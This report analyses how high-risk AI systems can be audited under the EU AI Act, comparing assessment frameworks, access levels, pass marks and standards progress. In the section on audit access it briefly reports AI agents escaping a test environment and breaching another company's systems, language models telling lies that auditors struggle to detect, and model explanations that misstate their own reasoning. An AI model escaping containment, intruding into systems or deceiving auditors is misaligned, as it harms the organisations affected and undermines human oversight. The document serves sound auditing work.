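A draft European standard, EN 18229-1, may settle some of this. VDE, a German engineering and standards association, reports that it covers how to choose which events to log through risk management and what logs must contain for later monitoring. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page lists 28 May 2026 as the start of the public enquiry and 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. The draft refers to an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by June 2026 (Smith,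 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). If the schedule holds, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months between publication and the date the requirements start to apply. That is tight, because providers can't retroactively log events they failed to record.

### The Fraunhofer auditability criteria

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) ask for more specific records in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. Their auditability criteria have the code TR-R-AU, where TR stands for transparency.

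The process starts with the harm that could follow if nobody can audit the system. From this, the developer decides which parts to document and whether outputs must be traceable or fully reproducible. The developer then sets a target for each criterion. At a minimum, the criteria must consider the source and storage of training and test data, the documentation of the system's architecture, the reproduction of outputs, and the logging of decisions. Six measures follow:

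| Code | What the developer must have |
|---|---|
| ME-01 | An archive of training and test data, with versions if the system retrains |
| ME-02 | A description of the software components, exact library versions and interfaces |
| ME-03 | Storage for data collected in operation and used to train or validate the model |
| ME-04 | Saved versions of the model's parameters, and of the training settings if it relearns |
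| ME-05 | Logs of inputs and outputs, and of intermediate results where reproduction requires them |
| ME-06 | Logs of users' queries and the explanations given, if the system has a process for answering them |

These measures would prevent many of the failures in the example above. ME-04 would stop the company from overwriting old models, and ME-05 would preserve the applications and scores. But none of the six measures requires anyone to try to reproduce an output, or to identify a person who can explain a design choice. ME-05 calls for the developer to show how its storage contributes to reproducibility, but a written explanation might be enough. Rerunning a sample of 200 decisions would be a better check.

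The developer also sets its own targets and is allowed to miss them as long as it documents the deviation. Tying the targets to risk is sensible, but an outsider should check that they are not too low.

Poretschkin and colleagues recognise that auditability can conflict with data protection and security. Keeping every CV makes decisions easier to reconstruct but requires holding personal data for longer, and detailed technical records could help an attacker. They leave these conflicts to a later step that weighs the aims against each other. One compromise would be to keep a random sample of applications for longer under restricted access. Auditors could then examine typical decisions, but could not investigate every complaint.

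### The Certification Readiness Matrix

*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) proposes scoring auditability with a grid called the Certification Readiness Matrix. Its rows are the phases of an AI system's life cycle, along with its organisational and physical setting. Its columns are seven aspects: security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability and explainability, traceability, and risk management. Each cell can receive a score from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability). The proposal grew out of a workshop held by Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (BSI), a German association of technical inspection organisations (TÜV-Verband) and a German research institute (Fraunhofer HHI).

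Traceability, risk management and, in part, performance scored highest because auditors could adapt existing methods. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability still needed the most work. Berghoff and colleagues thought breakthroughs that would make these areas fully auditable were unlikely in the near future.

The scores are weak evidence even for 2022. Berghoff and colleagues assigned them by intuition and warned readers not to overrate them. They scored the applications in ten workshop talks, then published only the highest score for each cell. If nine applications had scored 2 for robustness and one had scored 8, the matrix would show 8. The highest scores could also come from different applications, so it's possible that no single system had the combination of scores in the matrix. The group also designed the matrix after the workshop, so the speakers hadn't prepared their talks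 with it in mind.

The matrix also left out bias, data privacy and human oversight because the group covered only technical aspects of security and safety that it considered objectively assessable. These omissions are serious for a hiring or credit system.

Berghoff and colleagues planned to write scoring rules for every cell of the matrix within a year. BSI's page for *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022) mentions neither the rules nor an updated matrix, so it is unclear whether either was published. The matrix could still be useful if assessors filled it with measured percentages, such as the 92% above, because it would show at which phase evidence is no longer available.

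### What each kind of access allows

Under internal control, the provider can examine everything it built itself. Access becomes a problem when the system contains someone else's model, or when an outsider wants to check the provider's work.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Grey-box access lies between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers information beyond the model itself, such as documentation, code, training data and internal test results.

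For the CV-ranking system, the differences would look like this:

| Access | What an assessor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the current version ranks CVs that the assessor chooses | Where the training labels came from, and failures that the chosen CVs don't trigger |
| Documents and logs | Who made which choices, what the provider tested, and what it recorded about past rankings | Whether the documents describe the actual system correctly |
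| Weights and data | Whether reported results are reproducible, what errors the data contain, and which inputs make the model fail | Why the developers made their choices, and how recruiters use the rankings |

An assessor with the weights but no documents might find a flaw without being able to trace it to a decision, so more of one kind of access doesn't replace the other kinds.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't rule out failures, because a system has far too many possible inputs to test. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. Asking a language model to explain its own decision is a poor substitute for the weights, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached that decision.

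*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit requires, at minimum, the ability to query the system, because queries provide evidence about the specific system and work on any type of model. Queries can be the minimum without being sufficient. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditor is querying the real system and the developer hasn't adjusted it for the test.

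*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) trains small neural networks to act as auditors and varies their size, the number of queries and how much of the audited model they can see. In one task, the auditor estimates the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With reasonably large auditor networks, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so looking inside the model adds little.

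Access mattered much more when a simulated developer sometimes swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors that saw only the final predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they had. Access to raw scores and internal layers raised the average to about 0.7. An assessor who relies on outputs supplied by the provider may therefore be unable to tell whether they are genuine.

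Auditors detected lies by language models slightly better with 100 transcripts and one internal layer (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers (0.90). But even with full access and the most data, their score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. The models in the first two tasks were small and used synthetic data, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems.

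The quality of the data can matter as much as the type of access. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated fairness audits of models that predict reoffending and public health coverage. Tables of correct and incorrect predictions for each group were usually enough to measure a disparity, even with random noise added to protect privacy. In a real case, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such tables to examine a childcare benefit fraud system, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

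Individual records were less reliable in small samples, so an auditor could reach the wrong conclusion even with real records from the provider. When the true gap between Black and white people in the reoffending model was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed the wrong group at a disadvantage.

Notified bodies have stronger access rights than most outsiders. Under the European Commission's *Annex 7* text, they get full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary for their tasks, and can get access to the trained model and its parameters where necessary. But most Annex III systems never go to a notified body. Even a provider with full technical access may miss problems that appear only in use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single party can see all of a complex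 system's behaviour and risks.

A provider that builds on a general-purpose model may also struggle to find out what data it was trained on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies access to a detailed breakdown of the training data as experimental, meaning that it goes beyond current practice for outside evaluators.

Negotiations over access can also narrow the audit. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Such an investigation could score 100% on the access indicator proposed above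 if it were measured only against those seven questions. The assessor should therefore list the planned checks before negotiating access, and count every check the company refuses.

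## How do the existing assessment frameworks work?

Suppose an assessor finds that the CV-ranking system has a complete log and a working stop button, that it ranked 4% of qualified applicants in the bottom half in a test, and that two of its datasets have no description. Whether the system passes depends on the framework. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, the assessor would explain in writing why the remaining risks are or aren't acceptable. Under TÜV Austria's framework, the assessor might reject the test result because the sample was too small. An auditor certifying the company to ISO/IEC 42001 might not look at the test result.

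### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The auditability criteria described above are one part of the Fraunhofer catalogue. Poretschkin and colleagues divide its six dimensions of trustworthiness into 19 risk areas.

| Dimension | What it covers | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Unjustified disadvantages for people, for example from unbalanced training data | 2 |
| Autonomy and control | The division of tasks between people and the system, and what users know about it | 2 |
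| Transparency | Whether users and experts can understand, reproduce and audit the results | 4 |
| Reliability | Performance on normal, disturbed and out-of-scope inputs, and estimates of uncertainty | 5 |
| Safety and security | Injury, damage, manipulation and outages | 3 |
| Data protection | Personal data and trade secrets | 3 |

The developer first writes a short profile of the system, covering its task, inputs, outputs and components, and the settings where it should not be used. Next, the developer rates how much protection each dimension needs (low, medium or high), based on the damage a failure could cause. For fairness, a system that predicts machine failures rates low, speech recognition rates medium, and automated lending rates high. The CV-ranking system would also rate high, because it affects who gets a job.

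A dimension with a low rating drops out of the assessment, except for reliability, which always needs at least medium protection because random outputs would do just as well if errors didn't matter. This filter saves work, but it doesn't match the Act, under which a high-risk system must meet every requirement that applies to it. A provider that dropped fairness because its system handles no personal data would still have to examine its datasets for bias under Article 10.

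For each remaining risk area, the developer analyses the risks and sets objectives. For fairness, the developer lists the groups the system could disadvantage, starting with those protected by German equal treatment law, and decides which differences in treatment are justified. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of insurance, where a premium that depends on age may be appropriate but a car insurance premium that depends on gender is not. The provider of the CV-ranking system might decide that it is justified to favour relevant experience but not to mark people down for a career break.

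The developer then turns the objectives into criteria, with a metric and a target range wherever possible. The choice of metric can decide whether the system passes. Group fairness compares results between groups, such as the shares of qualified women and qualified men ranked in the bottom half. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar treatment. If the system marks down every CV with a career break, two similar people with the same break get the same score, so the system may look fair to individuals. But if more women than men have taken breaks, it will fail the group comparison.

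Poretschkin and colleagues set no universal thresholds, since a value that suits one application may be too lax or too strict for another. For example, they cite a recommendation for machine translation, where output is scored from 0 to 100 on how closely it matches a human translation. The recommended minimum score is 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters.

Once the criteria are set, the developer documents the measures taken to meet them. These can concern the data, the AI component, the software around it, or its operation. For each measure, the catalogue specifies whether the developer needs documentation, a test report, a description of a process, or some combination. An assessor can either just judge whether these documents are plausible, complete and appropriate, or also run independent tests, which give more assurance. Assessments under the same catalogue can therefore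 rest on very different evidence, and readers of the verdict need to know whether the assessor ran independent tests.

The assessor reaches a verdict first for each risk area, then for each dimension, and finally for the whole system. If the provider aimed for a gap of at most 3 percentage points between women and men and the test finds 6, the system doesn't automatically fail. The assessor records the gap, weighs it against the high protection rating for fairness, and considers conflicts with other dimensions. If the provider can plausibly show that the gap is unavoidable, for instance because closing it would make the rankings much less accurate, the assessor may accept it "within reasonable limits".

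This resembles the judgement in Article 9, which requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and it forces the assessor to give reasons that others can dispute. But it works badly for some requirements, such as Article 12, where a provider can't justify a missing log by pointing to good results elsewhere. "Reasonable limits" is also vague enough for an assessor to count a missed target as a pass, so the written verdict should list every missed criterion and the reason for accepting it.

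The catalogue covers only risks specific to machine learning, so it leaves code quality and hardware security to other standards. It also assumes one AI component per application. If one model extracted skills from CVs and another ranked the applicants, an assessor could examine each separately but would find no guidance on how their errors combine. For a system not yet in use, the assessor judges whether the monitoring plan would be sufficient, so someone should check later that staff carry out the monitoring.

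Poretschkin and colleagues wrote the catalogue in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026) announces a new edition that relates its dimensions and criteria in detail to the final Act. The new edition draws on trials with companies, and the project's partners included Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, and its standards institute, DIN.

### TÜV Austria's Trusted AI framework

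TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, centres its assessment on a statistical test. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's assessment catalogue, which covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The main concept is "functional trustworthiness", which an assessor establishes with a precise statistical definition of where the system will be used, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a test on independent samples from that setting.

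Take the limit used earlier, under which the system must put fewer than 5% of qualified applicants in the bottom half, with 95% confidence. The provider first defines the setting, such as German-language applications for office jobs in Austria, in enough detail that someone could draw a random sample from it. The assessor then draws 400 qualified applicants whose CVs played no part in development. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, the system would misplace about 20 of them on average, but it could easily misplace only 16 by luck. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the assessor can accept at most 12 errors:

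- 12 errors in 400 = 3%, which passes
- 16 errors in 400 = 4%, which does not pass, because the true rate could be as high as about 6%

A provider with a good system can therefore fail for lack of data. A system with a true error rate of 4% will pass this test only about one time in five. With 2,000 applicants, the assessor could accept up to 83 errors, and the same system would pass about two times in three.

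Defining the setting well matters as much as getting the arithmetic right. If the sample contains only applications to large employers, a small employer can learn little from the result. Schweighofer and colleagues list poor definitions of the setting among the problems they have met in real audits. Another is data leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during training. This could happen if the same person applied for two jobs and one CV went into the training data and the other into the test data. They also found developers who neglected biases or had no way to notice when the incoming data changed.

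Besides testing the system, the assessors examine the development team's competence, how the team gathered data and built the model, and how it monitors the system. This helps because a test covers only the measurable properties of the version tested.

An earlier edition of the catalogue was much narrower. According to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), it covered only low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It focused mainly on technical aspects and cybersecurity. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which introduced that edition, divides the catalogue into requirements and instructions for auditors. Only the requirements were to be public, and companies had to request them by email. Without the instructions, outsiders can't judge how strictly auditors apply the requirements.

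Developers may also find the statistical approach difficult. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) draws on TÜV Austria's pilot projects and reports that most serious commercial providers know they need this kind of evidence, but that even advanced developers struggled to implement and document the approach in enough detail for certification.

Companies can already buy the whole process from TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV Austria. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from the venture, lists an initial review, a gap analysis, technical inspections and finally certification by TÜV Austria. In the release, TRUSTIFAI's managing director argues that trust comes from verifiable evidence, not self-assessment. The company has an obvious commercial interest in this view, but the statistical test is a good argument for it, because another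 assessor could check the result by drawing a new sample.

The TÜV organisations will offer more certificates of this kind through a joint programme that begins regular operation in 2027, according to *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* (manage it). Companies can choose among three modules, and the evidence they need depends on the use and its risk. The pilot partners included the police of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. All these certificates are voluntary, so a provider whose hiring system has one must still carry out internal control under the Act.

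### CertAInty and capAI

The Swiss scheme CertAInty divides the work into much smaller steps. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes how Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed it with the certification company CertX. They derived its objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", each of which may be a process, a document or a technical method. They also identified 95 technical methods for assessing a model's transparency, explainability, reliability, robustness, safety and security.

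For example, one objective is for the applicant to define metrics for the system's performance and reliability. The applicant meets it by choosing suitable metrics for each task, defining the expected performance on the training, validation and test data, and justifying the choice. An assessor can trace a legal requirement to an objective, then to a means of compliance and, where relevant, to a measurement. Forster and colleagues track all this in Jira, a common project management tool, and run the technical methods in an automated pipeline. This makes it easier to repeat the tests when the model changes.

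| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance in total, but these counts are a poor guide to how thorough it is. An earlier version listed 100 means of compliance for the same 29 transparency objectives, nearly twice as many as the current version. The scheme also does not cover data governance, which Forster and colleagues planned to add next, or fairness and data privacy, which they planned to add after that. Without these, a certificate would leave out much of what Article 10 requires of a hiring system.

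The 95 methods don't establish what counts as good evidence either. Forster and colleagues note that researchers and companies developed most of the available testing toolboxes without regard to regulation, so it isn't clear how suitable they are for checking compliance. An applicant could also meet the example objective by setting a low target, the same weakness noted earlier for declared accuracy.

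The applicant also makes the first assessment of its system's risk, which determines how rigorous the evaluation will be. The certifier then checks that assessment against the Act's definitions. This is a sensible safeguard, and the Fraunhofer catalogue would benefit from a similar check on its protection ratings when a developer uses it without an outside assessor.

Researchers at the University of Oxford published capAI, an older procedure for companies that assess themselves, in 2022. They based it on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. The company works through a review protocol covering each stage of the system's life and keeps the result internal. Outsiders see only a summary that the company prepares for the EU database and, if it chooses to publish one, a scorecard for customers. The procedure resembles the internal control that most providers will use, but its legal references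 are out of date, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

### BSI's catalogues, from AIC4 to A5

BSI began with the narrower problem of AI services in the cloud. A company that uses such a service has to judge whether it is secure enough, but usually can't see the provider's safeguards. AIC4, published in 2021, is a set of criteria for auditing these services. It extends C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud security, and assumes the provider already meets the C5 criteria. For example, C5 requires systematic risk management, and AIC4 adds that the provider must consider attacks specific to AI.

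AIC4's criteria cover robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias, but mainly as they affect information security. According to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, AIC4 considers bias only where it affects security, because BSI has no mandate to rule on ethical questions. A hiring system could therefore have a clean AIC4 report and still discriminate. The audit also doesn't establish whether the provider processes personal data lawfully.

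For explainability, the provider analyses whether its customers need explanations, takes measures if they do, and documents the limits of those measures. BSI concedes that how far an auditor can check explainability or robustness is an open question. Poretschkin and colleagues criticise AIC4 for specifying its AI requirements too loosely and giving no guidance on how to check whether a particular system meets them.

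BSI wrote the AIC4 criteria but doesn't choose the auditors, take part in the audits or review the reports. Providers can't be certified against AIC4, so customers have to read the report and decide whether the service is good enough for their intended use. BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria continues.

In 2025, BSI followed with more specific criteria for the financial sector and for federal agencies, according to *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), a notice from the security consultancy usd. BSI's QUAIDAL catalogue covers only training data. It breaks down ten quality criteria, such as representativeness and diversity, into data components, then practical measures, and finally 143 metrics and methods. A company training a CV-ranking model could use it to choose how to measure whether older applicants are sufficiently represented.

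QUAIDAL is the BSI catalogue closest to Article 10, but the two are not equivalent. According to heise online's *Data quality*, BSI describes the Act as requiring data that are "relevant, representative, accurate and complete".

The Act requires only that data be "sufficiently" representative and as free of errors as possible, so a dataset could comply without matching BSI's description. QUAIDAL also does not assess the finished system, which can perform badly even when the model was trained on good data.

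In July 2026, BSI published a draft of a broader framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5). According to usd's *A5* (2026), the framework is for everyone who develops, operates or oversees AI systems, and the consultation on the draft ran until 31 August 2026. The first criteria form a baseline module that applies to any technology and any use. The audit method follows C5 and is based on the international auditing standard ISAE 3000.

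A baseline for every use can't include limits specific to one use, such as how many qualified applicants a hiring system may place wrongly. Unless later modules add such limits, the provider or the auditor will have to set them.

### What an ISAE 3000 opinion covers

Auditors use ISAE 3000 when they check something other than past financial statements. It is the basis of C5 reports, as the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) notes. The standard contains no requirements for AI. It governs how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports a conclusion. The criteria come from a separate source, here A5.

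The conclusion can give one of two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states that, in their opinion, the company met the criteria in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to their attention suggesting that the company had not met the criteria. If the auditor finds serious problems, they can qualify the opinion or give an adverse one. They can also decline to give an opinion if they can't get enough evidence, which is close to the verdict "could not be determined" proposed above.

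C5 also has two types of report. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Suppose the company's control is that a recruiter reviews every ranking. For a type 1 report, the auditor would check that the procedure exists and makes sense. For a type 2 report, the auditor might also sample 40 rankings from the past six months and look for evidence of a review. For either type, the auditor would need to find out how often recruiters catch a wrong ranking only if the criteria required it.

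An opinion with reasonable assurance is therefore good evidence that a company did what it described, but it doesn't guarantee that the system is accurate or fair, that it complies with the Act, or that the controls will keep working next year. The phrase "in all material respects" also allows for smaller failures. BSI similarly warns that the existence of an AIC4 report doesn't mean the service's robustness or data quality is adequate for a particular use. Customers should read the criteria and the recorded deviations before relying on the opinion.

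### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Saxton (2026), in *ISO/IEC 42001*, divides the standard into 65 items. The first two are to understand the organisation's context and to identify interested parties and their requirements. An auditor can check both without examining the CV-ranking system.

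The auditor may well look at records from the CV-ranking system, but only as a sample of how the company works. If the company measured a 12% error rate, recorded it, assigned someone to fix it and followed its own procedure, that could count in its favour. The certificate would be valid even though the product failed its 5% limit, so it does not prove to a buyer that the product is good.

A certificate's reliability also depends on who issues it. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, and DIN (2026) lists a draft that would adopt it as a European standard.

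EN 18286, the European standard for Article 17, also concerns the organisation rather than the product. It was mentioned earlier as a draft, but Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* lists a 2026 edition.

### Comparing the verdicts

These frameworks would do little to help an employer choose between two CV-ranking products. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that assessments should produce standardised results that let buyers rank systems by trustworthiness, and that an independent institution should assess systems as people actually use them. It finds that no existing instrument meets all its conditions.

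The Fraunhofer approach tailors criteria to each system, which makes systems harder to compare, since two products could both pass after their developers chose different metrics. TÜV Austria's test would allow a comparison if both providers used the same setting, metric and sampling method. A single trustworthiness score would make comparison easier still, but someone would have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a given loss of fairness. Publishing the measured values with the setting and metric would be better, because employers could then weigh them for themselves.

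None of these frameworks is the Act's own procedure, and none creates a presumption of conformity by itself. Standards bodies are working on guidance that fits the Act more closely. DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework* describes a planned standard for carrying out conformity assessment under the Act, through either internal control or a notified body. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists a draft international standard for organisations designing assessment schemes. Until such standards are finished, a provider can use the existing frameworks to gather evidence, but must itself match that evidence to the Act's requirements.

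| Framework | Object assessed | Documents and tests | Who assesses | Form of the verdict | Fit with the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer catalogue | One machine-learning application | Both, depending on the risks; independent tests are optional | The developer or an outside assessor | A written argument about the remaining risks | Closest to Article 9; the new edition relates its criteria to the Act |
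| TÜV Austria | An application and its development | Documents, plus a statistical test on independent data | TÜV Austria | A certificate | Strongest on testing under Articles 9 and 15 |
| CertAInty | An AI system throughout its life | Processes, documents and technical methods | A certifier, which also checks the applicant's risk rating | A certificate | Data governance, fairness and privacy still to be added |
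| capAI | An AI system and its development | Mostly documents | The provider | An internal record, a summary and an optional scorecard | Designed for self-assessment, but based on the 2021 proposal |
| AIC4 | A cloud provider's controls for an AI service | Mostly evidence about controls | An outside auditor | An audit report, with no certificate | Partial, mainly on security under Article 15 |
| QUAIDAL | Training data | 143 metrics and methods | Whoever is responsible for the data | Measurements, with no verdict on the system | Article 10 |
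| A5 draft | AI systems and the controls around them | Depends on the criteria; the baseline is the same for every use | An outside auditor | An assurance opinion | Intended to support compliance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Documents, records and interviews, with no required product test | A certification body | A certificate for the organisation | Overlaps with Article 17 |

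## Who decides what counts as passing?

In the earlier examples, the CV-ranking system passes if it puts fewer than 5% of qualified applicants in the bottom half. The provider chose that limit and could have chosen 2% or 15%, because Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and Article 9 requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable.

For now, the provider decides almost alone what counts as passing, though the Act narrows the choice a little. Article 9 requires thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, and Article 8 requires the provider to take account of the state of the art, so a company whose competitors reach a 3% error rate would struggle to defend 15%. Standards bodies can also write a limit into a harmonised standard, and the Commission can set one in a common specification. Once the system is on sale, an authority or a court can decide that the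 provider's limit was too lax.

### The same error rate in two uses

Suppose a second company sells software that sorts emergency calls, which is also a high-risk use under Annex III. It wrongly puts 5% of life-threatening calls in the slow queue, the same error rate as the CV-ranking system. With invented but plausible figures, the consequences look like this:

| | Emergency calls | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
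| Cases | 10,000 life-threatening calls | 10,000 qualified applicants |
| Errors at 5% | 500 calls in the slow queue | 500 applicants in the bottom half |
| Share that staff notice and correct | 60% | 30% |
| Errors that remain | 200 | 350 |
| Harm | 20 deaths, if one delay in ten is fatal | 350 lost interviews |

The same arithmetic can run backwards, from an acceptable harm to a pass mark. If a health ministry would accept at most one death per 10,000 such calls, then:

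- pass mark = 1 / (10,000 × 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.25%

The emergency system's error rate is twenty times too high. For hiring, someone would first have to decide how many lost interviews are acceptable, and no measurement can determine that number. Studies can estimate how many errors staff catch and how often a delay kills, but setting the limit at one death rather than two is a decision for the ministry.

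What the system replaces also matters. Suppose dispatchers working without it would leave 3% of life-threatening calls in the slow queue, causing 30 deaths per 10,000 calls. The system would then prevent ten of those deaths but still miss the ministry's limit by a factor of twenty. Article 9 doesn't specify whether "acceptable" means safe enough in absolute terms or safer than current practice, and a provider will prefer whichever reading lets its system pass.

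A limit on one kind of error is also easy to game. The emergency system could treat 0% of urgent calls as minor by putting every call in the fast queue, but ambulances would arrive late for everyone. It needs a second limit on minor calls treated as urgent, and the balance between the two limits determines who waits for an ambulance.

In hiring, the harm from each error depends on how widely employers use the product. An applicant whom one employer overlooks can apply to another, but if most employers in a region buy the same system, it may put the same person in the bottom half at all of them. Errors can also be concentrated in one group without raising the overall error rate much. If a tenth of the applicants are over 55 and the system misplaces 14% of them but only 4% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 5%.

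### One standard in force and nine areas to go

The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies writing the AI standards, adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

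CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for the management systems of AI providers in any sector. The standard therefore addresses Article 17, but not the requirements for the AI system itself in Articles 9 to 15 or the assessment procedure in Article 43.

The consumer organisation ANEC points out in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that EN 18286 also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. A company needs procedures for all four, but addressing them in EN 18286 doesn't extend the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15. EN 18286 also doesn't free a biometric provider from using a notified body, because the option to do without one depends on standards for the system's own requirements.

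The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, which its *General FAQ* lists. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are three separate areas. Bias has no area of its own, so the table places it with data, as Article 10 does.

| Area | Article | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026, in the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | Draft EN 18229-1; public enquiry opened in May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |
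| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285, listed as a project that began in October 2024 |
| Risk management | 9 | In draft |
| Data, including bias | 10 | In draft |
| Transparency | 13 | In draft |
| Human oversight | 14 | In draft |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | In draft |

In February 2025, about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fit together. The European Commission described this review in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission added that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

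Of the missing standards, prEN 18285 would probably be the second most useful to most providers, after the one on accuracy, because they will assess themselves. DIN notes that providers of systems that are not high-risk can also use it voluntarily.

Two of the international standards mentioned earlier, ISO/IEC 42006 on certification bodies and ISO/IEC 42007 on designing assessment schemes, seem unlikely to settle how accurate a hiring system must be. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't deal with products, and ISO/IEC 42007 leaves the content of each scheme to its designers. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025) dates the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 to February 2025. ISO/IEC 42007 is at an earlier stage, with a draft that DIN dates to August 2026 and a public enquiry until 3 November.

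An international standard may also fail to fit the Act. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible basis for Article 17 and rejected it because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act, and their management systems have different aims.

### Whether the standards will contain pass marks

Outsiders can't easily check the draft standards for pass marks. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and others can comment only once a draft reaches public enquiry. The public material suggests that the standards will mostly let providers set their own pass marks.

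The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes the standards from JTC 21, the responsible committee, as focused on procedure and documentation. EN 18286 fits that description.

The European Commission describes good criteria for reviewing standards, but none of them requires a numerical limit. Under these criteria, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and let others verify compliance objectively. A standard should also avoid interpreting the legal requirements. A committee that declared 5% an "appropriate" error rate for hiring would come close to doing that, so it has a reason to let the provider choose the acceptable rate.

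In The European Files, the standards bodies describe their work as turning abstract legislation into measurable criteria. Those criteria need not include pass marks, since a standard could specify exactly how to measure an error rate and still let the provider set the limit.

There are decent reasons to leave out numerical limits. Finding one figure for every use is difficult, fixed limits can become outdated as systems improve, and providers may stop improving their systems once they reach the limit.

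A standard without numerical limits becomes a problem when it also gives a presumption of conformity, because public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity, as the Commission's FAQ acknowledges. Suppose the accuracy standard requires providers only to document an error limit and give reasons for it. A provider that set the limit at 15% and justified it in writing would have followed the standard, and an authority that considered 15% too high would have to prove it.

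A standard could reduce this problem by requiring the provider to show how it derived the limit, even if the standard set no numbers itself. For the emergency system, the provider would state the estimated deaths per uncorrected error, the share of errors that dispatchers catch, how well dispatchers perform without the system, the number of deaths it considers acceptable, and who accepted that number. Few managers would sign off on 20 deaths per 10,000 calls without asking for better evidence. A regulator could also dispute each figure separately.

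### Common specifications

The Commission can also adopt common specifications when standards don't comply with its request, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Common specifications would bind providers more tightly than a harmonised standard, because Article 41 requires a provider that doesn't follow them to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

The standards are clearly late, so the Commission could argue for adopting common specifications now. In its February 2026 reply, however, it said it was not planning them "at this stage". It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its review.

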